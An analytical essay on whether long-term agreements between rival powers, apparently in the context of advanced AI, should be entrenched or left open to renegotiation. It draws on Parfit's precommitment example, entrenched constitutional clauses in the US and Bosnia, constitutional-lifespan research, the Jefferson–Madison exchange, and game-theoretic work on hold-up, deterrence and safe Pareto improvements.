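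Besides force, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about ideas so catchy that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them, and which then discourage any further change of mind. A society might want protection against these too, but zealots believe that rival doctrines are like this. Protecting the freedom to argue is safer than protecting current conclusions, because no one has to know in advance which conclusions are right.

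### The Russian who did not trust his older self

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self".

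In middle age the Russian does ask his wife, and says that he releases her from her promise. Normally that would free her. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Most people make an exception when something clouds a person's judgement, as with a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, or Odysseus tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. The Russian's judgement is not clouded, but Parfit thinks his wife may still plausibly consider herself bound. In his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections that can weaken, so she can see the young man she married as an earlier self who no longer exists and therefore cannot release her.

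Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the two selves are so distinct that the older man cannot cancel the promise, the younger man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife as well, so perhaps her promise no longer binds her. She may not even be his wife any more, because marriage vows end when a spouse dies. Beck concludes that nobody in such a world could sincerely make a long-term promise.

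His objection is more serious for states, whose later citizens really are different people. Yet if no generation could bind the next, rivals could not rely on a treaty for longer than a generation, and the commitment problem would return.

Much of the sympathy for the young Russian comes from his cause. A different heir might believe that peasants are unfit to own land and, fearing that age will soften him, make his wife promise never to let him give any away. Everything else is the same, but most people would hope that she breaks her word. Neither the younger nor the older self has authority just because of when he held his views, since the older one may have grown wiser or only more comfortable.

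A person in one state of mind can often respect what they will want in another. In a lecture on self-command (Tanner Lectures website, 2024), Schelling observes that someone who has just eaten breakfast has no appetite for dinner but can still choose one sensibly. The Russian refuses in advance to give his older self's wishes this kind of consideration.

Odysseus knows what the song will do to his judgement, and he needs the ropes only while he can hear it. The Russian's promise, however, covers a change of mind from any cause. He might remain a socialist but learn that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, and that a cooperative would serve them better. His wife would still have to refuse. Binding is wise when people can identify in advance something that would distort their judgement, and bind themselves only against that. If they treat any later disagreement as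 corruption, as an enforcer would if it counted all moral doubt as drift, binding is premature.

### Why a chance of improvement is enough

Suppose North rates an agreement's present terms at 100, on the scale it would use after reflecting well. If the terms stay open for a century, there is a 20 per cent chance that reflection will raise their value to 150 and an 80 per cent chance that worse influences will lower it to 90. Keeping them open has an expected value of 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 90 = 102, slightly more than the 100 from freezing them, even though decline is four times as likely as improvement.

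If the worse influences would instead lower the value to 50, keeping the terms open is worth only 70, and North should prefer to freeze them. But if the agreement can stop three quarters of the bad changes while still admitting the good ones, open terms are worth 100 again, the same as frozen terms. If it stops more, open terms are worth more. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a safeguard that also blocked some improvements would have to stop more than three quarters of the bad changes to break even. Still, a party that expects values to get worse on the whole can have reason not to freeze them, as long as reflection has a real chance of improving them and the agreement can keep out most of the changes for the worse.

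## What happened to past settlements that were made hard to change?

Every past settlement has depended on people to enforce it, so none has been impossible to break. But negotiators have often deliberately made agreements hard to change. We can learn from these cases what entrenchment can achieve and how later generations have escaped it, but not what would have happened without it. Nobody knows, for example, whether the United States would have held together if the slave states had not got the guarantees they demanded.

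### Two guarantees that no amendment could touch

The convention that drafted the American Constitution in 1787 shielded two main guarantees from amendment. One protected the slave trade until 1808. The other gives every state an equal vote in the Senate, which a state can lose only if it consents.

Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union with the power to stop them importing slaves. A committee proposed to protect the trade until 1800, and the convention extended this to 1808 with votes from New England. As part of the same bargain, southern delegates dropped their demand that shipping laws require a two-thirds majority. James Madison objected that twenty years was long enough to do all the harm anyone feared. An amendment could still have ended the trade early, so John Rutledge of South Carolina refused to accept the amendment procedure until the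 convention exempted the slave-trade clause.

The guarantee probably helped to bring both states into the union, though they may have been bluffing. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day the guarantee allowed. But South Carolina, which had closed its own trade in 1787, reopened it at the end of 1803 and brought in about 40,000 captives before the deadline. The expiry date only gave Congress the power to end the trade, and Congress used that power partly because slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland could sell people further south at better prices once imports stopped. The episode is therefore weak evidence that expiry dates bring moral progress, but it does show that a powerful interest can accept temporary protection and then let it lapse.

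Slavery itself had no expiry date. The number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. An amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so the fifteen states that still allowed slavery in 1860 could have blocked abolition in any union of fewer than 60 states. In March 1861, after seven states had seceded, Congress proposed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War ended the effort.

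The Civil War killed about 700,000 soldiers. The Thirteenth Amendment then abolished slavery in 1865, with the approval of 27 of the 36 states. Eight of the 27 had belonged to the Confederacy, and the last four of those eight to ratify did so under pressure from President Andrew Johnson. Americans followed the formal amendment procedure, but only after an army had made it possible.

The guarantee of equal Senate votes reassured the small states, which feared that the others might amend away their influence. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has almost 70 times as many as Wyoming, and every state still has two senators. The equal votes also helped protect slavery. In 1819 the House of Representatives voted to restrict slavery in Missouri, but the Senate refused. A rule that only distributes power can therefore entrench a moral wrong if it gives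 enough power to those who profit from the wrong.

### Peace in Bosnia, and who may be president

The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. It ended with an agreement, brokered by American diplomats in Dayton, Ohio, that included a new constitution. The constitution divides the highest offices among three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Voters in one half of the country, the Federation, elect a Bosniak and a Croat member of the presidency, and voters in the other half, Republika Srpska, elect a Serb member. The House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament, has five delegates from each group. Citizens who belong to none of the three groups can't hold any of these offices. A Serb who lives in the Federation, or a Bosniak who lives in Republika Srpska, can't run for the presidency.

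Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged these rules at the European Court of Human Rights and won in December 2009. The Council of Europe's *Sejdić and Finci group v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) summarises the reasoning in this and later cases. The Court accepted that the drafters had been trying to end a brutal war during a very fragile ceasefire, and that peace had required the approval of all three peoples. But in a 2014 case brought by a woman who declined to declare an ethnic affiliation, it found no remaining reason to keep the rules.

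Peace has held since 1995, though foreign troops also helped keep it, and the rules are still in force. Bosnia held four general elections under them between 2010 and 2022, while the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted five interim resolutions. In November 2022, the leaders of a dozen parties promised limited constitutional changes within six months of forming governments at every level. That deadline passed in August 2024 without concrete progress. One applicant in a related case, a Serb living in the Federation, died while the rules were still in place.

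In January 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed a new working group on amendments and urged the parties to agree (*The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). In July judges loosened the system a little by allowing Slaven Kovačević to stand for the Croat seat in the presidency, over a Croat party's objections (Dnevni avaz, *Mujanović nakon odluke Suda BiH*, 2026). The political scientist Jasmin Mujanović said the court had explicitly rejected "legitimate representation", the idea that Croat voters should choose the Croat member. But Finci was still waiting for change just before the election of 4 October (Oslobođenje, *Izraelski Haaretz uoči izbora u BiH*, 2026). Nationalists won that election, the fifth since the judgment. Fajtova (2026), in *The Bosnian Political Carousel*, attributes the record-low turnout to a sense of resignation.

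Officials told the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina that the country had carried out 83 per cent of the Court's judgments concerning it, but not the five on discrimination in elections. Those five require a constitutional amendment, which must pass the House of Peoples, where the people whom the rules exclude cannot sit. The European Union has made the reform a condition of membership. Most Bosnians might gain from joining, but the politicians who would have to agree to the reform could lose their offices, and the EU can't offer them new ones.

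Dayton also has an outside enforcer with discretion, the High Representative, who can impose laws and dismiss officials. In 2023 High Representative Christian Schmidt amended the Federation's constitution to break a deadlock. ThePrint reported that a new government had needed the support of a Croat president and two vice-presidents, one Bosniak and one Serb, and that one party was blocking it. Schmidt said he acted because the constitution did not resolve such situations, but many politicians accused him of violating democratic process. The office has also helped to keep the settlement in force. In 2025 a court banned Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, from public office for six years for defying the High Representative's decisions. Republika Srpska has since annulled a law that would have stopped it from applying rulings of the country's Constitutional Court.

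### How common are unamendable clauses?

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai (2014) found at least one unamendable clause in about 17 per cent of national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and more than half of those adopted since. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* lists typical subjects of such clauses, including human rights, minority rights, religion, and disputes that once caused bitterness. It warns that even a parliamentary consensus with strong public support might not be enough to change one.

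Some of these clauses protect values that most people still hold. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment affecting the principle of human dignity. Others protect the opinions of a particular moment. After the 1974 revolution, Portugal adopted a constitution that made collective ownership of the main means of production unamendable. By 1989 most politicians no longer wanted this, so parliament removed it from the list of unamendable principles. Judge Cardozo's remark that the clause which forbids a change "may be changed like any other" was true here too. Some American lawyers think equal voting in the Senate could be ended the same way, by first repealing the clause that protects it and then changing the voting rule, but nobody has tried.

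### How long do constitutions last?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutional systems that independent states had adopted since 1789. They estimated the risk that each would end in a given year, using a method that accounts for the 192 still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended within 18 years, and only 19 per cent lasted 50.

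Ease of amendment seemed to help constitutions last much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how likely an amendment would be under each constitution's procedure if everything else were average. They could not just count amendments, because the same political upheavals lead countries both to amend constitutions and to replace them. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

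One explanation for why constitutions that are hard to amend get replaced is that rulers sooner or later want something the constitution forbids, and they have less reason to replace it if they can amend it. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendments for ten years, and the country replaced it in 1831. Replacement also tends to change much more than amendment does. Across 92 features, constitutions amended in a given year correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions, but new constitutions correlated at only 0.53 with their predecessors.

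A document can therefore last because its contents can change. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, and that Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's to how easy it is to change. When Norwegians adopted it in 1814, it banned Jews from entering the country. The poet Henrik Wergeland campaigned against the ban, and parliament rejected repeal three times before approving it by the required two-thirds majority in 1851. Norway corrected this mistake in 37 years without replacing the constitution or fighting a war. But amendment can also make a constitution worse, as when several Latin American presidents used it to lift their own term limits.

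The survival figures are less reliable than they look. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, note that the methodologists Epstein and Martin severely criticised the use of statistics in the work that produced them. Two of that work's three authors, Ginsburg and Melton, have since changed their view of amendment rules. Their 2014 paper, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that the written rule predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", which they measure by how often a country amended its previous constitution. This weakens the comparison between 70 and 13 per cent, which relied on estimates of flexibility based on written rules.

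The new measure has problems too. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that it makes American amendment culture look "fossilized", because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required every state's consent, so the written rule may explain the result. The present Constitution is an outlier in any case. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122.

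Even if the figures are right, they don't show that flexible agreements between rivals would last. A country that abandons its constitution usually survives and writes another, but rivals that abandon a treaty may go to war.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison from Paris to propose that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. His letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not spend what belongs to the next. Jefferson argues that a person can't oblige his successors to pay his debts out of land that stops being his when he dies, and that a whole generation can't do so either, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

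Jefferson based his figure of 19 years on a French table of 23,994 deaths. In a society with that many births a year and the same lifespans, half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up. After that, he argued, most of the people who agreed to a law are gone, and enforcing it is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a generation can simply repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that this would be enough only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, and that no form of government makes this possible. He argued that representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. When a law expires, those who want to keep it must win a vote, rather than those who want to end it. This is also a reason to doubt that mutual release keeps an agreement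 open.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the land, and owe something in return. A country might borrow to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations, and 19 years might be too short to repay the debt. Madison thought it enough that later generations should not owe more than they had received.

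Madison also expected expiry to do harm in practice. A government that people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would create factions, and if they failed to agree in time, the country would have no government. If the laws of property lapsed, those who wanted to restore them would fight those who wanted to change them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. Madison therefore preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. Without such an assumption, he argued, even majority rule would not bind anyone who had come of age after its adoption.

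The evidence on how long constitutions last fits Madison's practical worries better than Jefferson's hopes. Constitutions are already replaced about as often as Jefferson wanted, but mostly through crises and seizures of power. Elkins and colleagues found that stable democracies generally have durable constitutions, with France as one of the few exceptions, but they warn that this doesn't show which causes which. Almost no country has tried replacing its whole constitution on a fixed schedule, so there is little evidence about planned expiry.

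Madison's assumption of consent works only for people who are able to object. Enslaved Americans never consented to the Constitution, and nobody with power counted their dissent. Under Jefferson's rule, the Constitution, in effect since 1789, would have lapsed in 1808, the same year its protection of the slave trade ended. The southern states might then have demanded new guarantees, or left the Union half a century earlier than they did. Jefferson himself owned hundreds of slaves, who would have had no vote on whether to renew his expiring laws.

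Madison did see value in the principle as a way to stop one generation from imposing unjust burdens on the next. Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes Jefferson to support a narrower idea, that major laws and institutions created around the arrival of AGI should lapse unless renewed.

### How people got out

When a settlement's own procedures offered no practical way out, people often escaped it by other means. The Articles of Confederation declared the union perpetual and required every state's consent to amend them, which let Rhode Island alone block a national import duty in 1782. The Philadelphia convention ignored this rule and declared that the new American Constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

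That constitution required the free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Many northerners refused. Crowds rescued captured fugitives, and juries declined to convict the rescuers. When three men escaped to a Union fort in Virginia in May 1861, General Benjamin Butler would not send them back, and thousands of others soon fled to the army. In 1862 Congress forbade army officers to return fugitives.

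East Germany's 1974 constitution declared the country "forever and irrevocably" allied with the Soviet Union. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire. East Germany ceased to exist a year later, when it joined West Germany.

Judges have also used interpretation to get around a settlement's rigid terms. After Northern Ireland's peace agreement of 1998, the law gave the new assembly six weeks to elect its two leaders and required fresh elections if it failed. In 2001 the assembly elected them two days late. Fresh elections might have produced a majority that would have dismantled power-sharing. The House of Lords upheld the late election by three votes to two. Bell (2020) explains that the majority judges interpreted the law as effectively leaving open what could happen after a missed deadline, because the whole purpose of the agreement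 was to make government possible.

All of these escapes depended on people who could have enforced the rules and chose not to. An AI enforcer of the kind described earlier might remove that choice. It would have returned the fugitives from the fort and called the election in Northern Ireland. It might even have kept slavery alive by preventing secession. The southern states would then have kept the seats in Congress that they gave up when they left, and they could have used those seats to block the Thirteenth Amendment.

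However, people have used the same exits to escape good settlements. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states evaded it for most of a century with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence, while federal courts and officials mostly let them. A tireless enforcer would have prevented this enormous wrong. Judges have also used interpretation in this way, as when the Supreme Court read the Constitution in 1857 as denying citizenship to all Black Americans.

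Informal exits favour whoever can persuade or outnumber the enforcers, which isn't reliably the better side. In 1861 and 1989 they happened to help people the settlement had wronged. If an AI enforcer closes these exits, the drafters will have to decide in advance who can reopen the agreement. Enslaved people had no seat at the Philadelphia convention, and people like Finci have none in the House of Peoples, so a right to reopen the agreement that belonged only to the signatories would not have helped either group.

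## Does a right to renegotiate destroy credibility?

A right to reopen an agreement does not always make it less credible. The damage depends mainly on whether one party can reopen the terms without the others' consent, and on what happens if the new talks fail. Drafters who want to let later generations correct an agreement therefore have some control over how much credibility it loses.

### When both sides want the change

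Suppose an agreement gives North 6 units a year and East 4, and they later discover terms that would give them 7 and 5. If any change requires both parties' consent, the right to renegotiate doesn't make their commitments to each other less credible, because North will never get less than the 6 units it counted on when it signed unless it agrees to.

People outside the deal don't have this protection. If North and East also agreed to leave a small neighbour alone, they might later find that both would gain by dividing it up. North and East could still rely on each other, but the neighbour couldn't rely on either of them unless it too could veto changes to the deal.

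A change that both sides want can also do harm if the old terms were meant to influence what someone did beforehand. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies contracts that the parties can renegotiate after one of them has chosen how hard to work but before anyone sees the results. Suppose hard work raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, and the worker gets 100 for success and nothing for failure. A worker who has worked hard and dislikes risk may prefer a guaranteed 70 to an 80 per cent chance of 100. The employer would also rather pay 70, because the original contract would cost 80 on average. But a worker who expects this switch has no reason to work hard. The paper shows that the employer therefore can't be certain of getting a high level of effort. Two powers that rewarded each other for the results of safety research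 might have the same problem, since both could want to insure against bad luck once the research was done.

### Paying first and bargaining later

A different danger, which economists call "hold-up", arises when one party has to pay its share of the costs early. Suppose a supplier spends 6 on a machine that makes parts for a single customer. The parts are worth 10 to the customer and nothing to anyone else. At an agreed price of 7, the supplier would earn 1 and the customer 3. But if the customer can reopen the price once the machine exists, the supplier has already spent the 6, so the two bargain over the full 10. An equal split gives the supplier 5, which is a loss of 1. A supplier who foresees this won't build the machine, and the two lose the 4 they would have gained together.

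A power that gives up its lead at signing is in the supplier's position. Suppose North is ahead in AI, and the agreement requires it to dismantle some of its chip factories and open its laboratories to inspectors, a loss it values at 6. The agreement produces benefits worth 10, and East promises North 7 of them. If East can reopen the terms after North has given up its lead, and the two then split the benefits equally, North gets 5 and ends up 1 worse off than if it hadn't signed. North will therefore refuse to sign, and neither side will get the benefits.

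Mutual release doesn't cause this problem, because North would refuse to reopen the terms. North would also sign if it expected to get more than 60 per cent of the benefits in any new talks. North could instead give up its lead in ten small steps and collect payment after each, so that it never has much at risk. But East loses nothing by reopening the terms after the last step. If North foresees this, it won't take the last step, which gives East a reason to reopen the terms after the ninth, and so on back to the first step. A partial lead may also be worth very little.

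It is often impracticable for the parties to write terms for every situation in order to avoid renegotiation. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how far a built-in procedure for revising the price could fill the gaps in a contract. They concluded, among other things, that such procedures are severely limited because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one.

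For example, North and East might agree that each will report how much North's sacrifice cost and, to keep the reports honest, that both will pay a large fine to an outsider if the reports differ. But if the reports do differ, both will want to cancel the fine, and if East expects that, it can safely understate the cost.

### Forgiving a breach

Renegotiation can undermine deterrence in the same way. Suppose East gains 3 by breaking an agreement, and North can respond with a punishment that costs East 5 and North 2. If East is sure that the punishment will follow, breaking the agreement leaves it 2 worse off, so it complies. After a breach, though, both would like to avoid the punishment. They would save 7 together, and East can offer North a payment for calling it off. If East keeps a share *s* of the saving, breaking the agreement pays when

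3 − 5 + 7*s* > 0, or *s* > 2/7.

| East's share of the 7 saved | What East pays North | East's net gain from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −2 |
| Two sevenths | 3 | 0 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Five sevenths | 0 | 3 |

Deterrence therefore works only if North can bargain for more than five sevenths of the saving, which means a payment of more than 3. East then still loses by breaking the agreement, and North never has to carry out the punishment. If they split the saving equally, however, East profits from the breach.

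*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines this problem for two parties who deal with each other repeatedly. The usual explanation for cooperation between such parties is that each fears retaliation. In the original game, for example, North and East might threaten that after any breach both will break the agreement forever, which would give each 1 per round instead of 3. Farrell and Maskin doubted such threats because after a breach one side could propose that they overlook it and carry on as before, and both would gain.

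A plan is "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never puts the parties in a situation that both would want to swap for another part of the same plan. Permanent mutual retaliation fails this test, but a period of penance passes it. Suppose North has cheated. In the next round, North must keep the agreement while East breaks it, so North gets 0 and East gets 4. Then both go back to keeping the agreement. East won't excuse North from the penance, because it prefers 4 to the usual 3. North will accept the penance, because refusing would bring it only 1 and the penance would start again. North therefore gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 3 in the next. This deters both sides from cheating if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

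Farrell and Maskin also derived a general condition. Patient parties can sustain a given division of the gains if each can hold an offender below the offender's normal payoff, whatever the offender does, while getting at least its own. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) identified an error in the proof that this condition is sufficient and repaired the proof using slightly more demanding conditions. The penance example doesn't depend on that proof, because it can be checked directly from the payoffs.

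In some situations, the players would renegotiate any punishment. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1 and the loser nothing, and both get nothing if they choose the same object. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but only 1/3 each by playing at random. During any punishment, the offender has a reply that earns it at least as much as the punisher gets. The punisher therefore can't hurt the offender without losing something too, so both would prefer to call off the punishment. Without a credible threat, the players are left with 1/3 each. This game is unusual. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof plan that wastes nothing.

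That plan may not work for every division of the gains, however. Farrell and Maskin found that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than about 32 per cent of it. If a firm with a smaller share cheats, the other has to keep the cheat's profit below that share while still earning its own large share. This is difficult because the cheat can always undercut the other firm's price. Very lopsided treaties might be hard to protect for a similar reason.

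All these results require another round of interaction. A side that breaks an agreement by seizing a decisive strategic advantage won't stay to accept punishment. Deterring such a breach requires something the offender has already put at risk, such as a deposit held by an enforcer. If a forfeited deposit goes to an outsider, both sides may want to cancel the forfeit and share the money. If it goes to the injured side, they gain nothing jointly by cancelling, because whatever the offender keeps, the injured side loses.

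### Designing the next negotiation

Parties that can't prevent renegotiation may still be able to decide in advance how it will go. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994), Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey considered a buyer and a seller who can observe each other's investments but can't prove them to a court. They showed that the two can typically still invest efficiently and share risk well, as long as the original contract determines what happens if renegotiation breaks down and gives one party all the bargaining power.

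In the machine example, suppose the supplier must deliver the parts and the customer must pay 7 unless both agree otherwise. Lawyers call the right to have a contract carried out, rather than receive damages, "specific performance". The customer can still ask for a lower price, but the supplier can refuse and collect the 7, so it is safe to build the machine.

Suppose the customer must invest too, by spending 2 on new equipment that makes the parts worth 3 more to it. Under the default terms it gets the parts at a fixed price, so it keeps the whole 3, which covers its investment even if it gains nothing from later talks. If the supplier has all the bargaining power, it gets everything the talks add to the default, so it has a reason to make any investment that increases this gain by more than the investment costs.

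The parties can give one side all the bargaining power by making delay expensive for the other. In the standard bargaining model, where the sides take turns making offers, the side that loses more by waiting accepts worse terms. Aghion and colleagues suggest penalties for delay, or a financial "hostage", a deposit that the holder eventually returns without interest. If the customer has deposited 100 and could have earned 5 per cent on it elsewhere, each year of talks costs the customer 5 and the supplier nothing.

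North and East could use the same methods. Their agreement could entitle North to its 7 by default, which would solve the hold-up problem. It could also make delay expensive for whichever side has breached it. In the deterrence example, East would then keep almost none of the 7 saved by calling off the punishment, so it would pay North nearly 5 and the breach would leave it worse off. Firms can rely on courts to enforce a default and hold a deposit, but great powers would need an enforcer of the kind described earlier.

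These provisions could also make moral correction expensive. If North has all the bargaining power and East comes to believe a term is cruel, North can charge East nearly everything the change is worth to East. A poor party, or one with many such terms to change, might not be able to afford to act on its better values.

### When one side has grown stronger

If an agreement ends unless the parties agree on new terms, each side's power during the new negotiation will largely determine what it gets. Forethought raises this concern about agreements that cover only the first 20 years or so, after which the parties negotiate again. If one side has become more powerful by then, it can demand most of the gains, and the other loses much of the insurance it signed up for.

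As the date approaches, the two sides may also race to strengthen their positions. Suppose North and East will have 10 units to divide, and each can spend 1 beforehand to strengthen its position. If neither does, they will divide the units equally. If only one does, it will get 7 and the other 3.

| | East holds back | East builds up |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| North builds up | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

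Each does better by building up regardless of what the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 5. By setting an expiry date, the original agreement recreated the commitment problem. Forethought warns that the agreement might then unravel before it expires.

The race would be pointless if the old terms stayed in force whenever talks failed and the enforcer could still uphold them. This would protect the weaker side, because neither side could use its new strength to threaten the other with a worse result. But whoever benefited from the old terms could keep them forever, along with any moral mistakes they contain, by refusing every proposal. If the old terms ended when talks failed, both sides would have a reason to negotiate, but the stronger side could dictate the result. The rule for failed talks therefore affects both credibility and openness.

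O'Keefe faced this problem when proposing that agreements made before advanced AI should postpone some decisions until the parties know more. A reader objected that making agreements easier to change could make the long run worse. One group may become far more powerful than everyone else soon after AGI, and the others will then need to be confident that it will keep its earlier promises to share resources and respect their values.

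O'Keefe replied that the parties would be using a procedure they had already accepted to settle what their obligations required, not to change them. This distinction is less helpful than it sounds, because a dominant power could put pressure on a procedure for settling terms as easily as on one for changing them. The rest of the reply is stronger. O'Keefe conceded that a powerful party might exploit flexibility, and that this danger would sometimes be too great to accept. Flexibility could still be worthwhile where rigid terms relied on an assumption about the world that AGI would probably overturn, and where the parties had a good enough procedure for settling the terms later.

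O'Keefe's report also offers a partial remedy, which is to choose default terms that restore the bargaining position each side was meant to have. For example, the side with the advantage might have to pay heavily if the talks fail. Suppose that without an agreement North could take 8 of the 10 units and East 1, and their conflict would destroy the last one. If they avoid the conflict and split that unit equally, North gets 8.5 and East 1.5. But if the original agreement requires North to pay East 3.5 if the talks fail, each side's fallback becomes 4.5, and an equal split of the remaining unit gives them 5 each.

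The payment has to be the right size. If North had to pay 5, East would end up with 6.5 and gain from North's success. The drafters can't know the right figure in advance, so someone would have to measure each side's strength later, and both sides would have reasons to mislead whoever did it. North must also be unable to avoid paying, so a default payment can correct a moderate shift in power but not one large enough for North to defeat the enforcer.

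A duty to negotiate constrains the parties much less than a default does. During the talks, it may stop them from making changes that are hard to reverse, and O'Keefe lists this restriction among the usual duties in international contracts. But it doesn't stop them from building up their strength before the talks begin, and some arbitrators have held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree".

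Restoring the original balance isn't always good, either. O'Keefe quotes Samuel Asante, who wrote in 1979 about contracts that foreign companies had obtained under colonial rule. Some terms favoured the companies so heavily that those terms could hardly survive the end of colonialism, and newly independent governments saw renegotiation as a legitimate part of decolonisation. In these cases the shift in power helped to correct an injustice. A default that restored each side's original position would have protected the companies' colonial privileges.

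### Agreeing in advance how to avoid the worst outcome

Some forms of renegotiation, such as the simulated war mentioned earlier, avoid a disaster without requiring either side to give up its bargaining position. Suppose North and East might fight over a territory worth 10. Each would suffer losses of 2 in a war, and North would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. North's expected gain from war is 6 − 2 = 4, and East's is 4 − 2 = 2. They could instead agree that if they would otherwise have gone to war, they will hold a lottery that gives North a 60 per cent chance of getting the territory and East a 40 per cent chance. The lottery is worth 6 to North and 4 to East, so both do better than in a war without lowering their demands.

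Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea, which they called a "safe Pareto improvement". This is a change to the parties' plans that never leaves any party worse off than the original plans would have, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. They considered people who act through representatives and can't estimate the odds of what those representatives will do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether parties that do estimate the odds, and try to maximise their own expected payoff, would also want such changes.

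In their main example, two people let AI assistants choose a meeting time. They meet only if both assistants choose the same time.

| What the assistants choose | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each person may tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot, expecting the other assistant to give way. If both assistants insist, nobody meets and both people get nothing. The same could happen to two powers that had committed their AI systems to incompatible demands.

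DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is a "renegotiation program", which each side adds to the program it would have used anyway. The programs can read each other's code, and each one follows these steps:

1. Check whether the other side's program can also renegotiate. If it can't, act as the original program would have.
2. Work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that result is wasteful and both sides have chosen the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement.
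4. If they have not chosen the same improvement, act as the original programs would have.

If both programs replace any clash with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0, and neither has to accept the other's favourite slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party never expects to lose by adding renegotiation steps to its program, if each side is certain that the others won't treat a program worse because it can renegotiate. Under that condition, even a tough bargainer has no reason to worry that being willing to renegotiate will look like weakness. When the other program can't renegotiate, or the parties want different improvements, the result is the same as it would be without those steps. When both parties want the same improvement, the result is at least as good.

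The two sides could still disagree about which improvement to choose. One might want to replace every clash with slot 1 and the other with slot 2, which would reproduce the original conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of results it would accept, and an agreed rule picks one from the overlap. Each set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets were fixed, a party that included a modest result in case it met a stubborn opponent might end up with that result even when a more generous opponent would have accepted a better one.

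Under similar assumptions, this method guarantees each side at least its lowest payoff from any efficient result, meaning one in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example that payoff is 1, which is a modest guarantee because each person could also have got 1 by giving way. When two powers are dividing a prize, the efficient results may include one in which the rival takes everything, and the method then guarantees only that a clash will be no worse than surrender. That would still be valuable if the alternative was nuclear war. But DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that parties won't always have a reason to go beyond this minimum.

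The proofs make the demanding assumptions that each side can read the other's code exactly, knows what every result is worth to the other, and agrees to act through programs. They also assume that the parties submit their programs at the same time. If one party moved first, its willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about its position, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case for later work. They suggest that governments could use a rougher version in climate talks, by passing laws that take effect only if other countries' laws contain certain terms.

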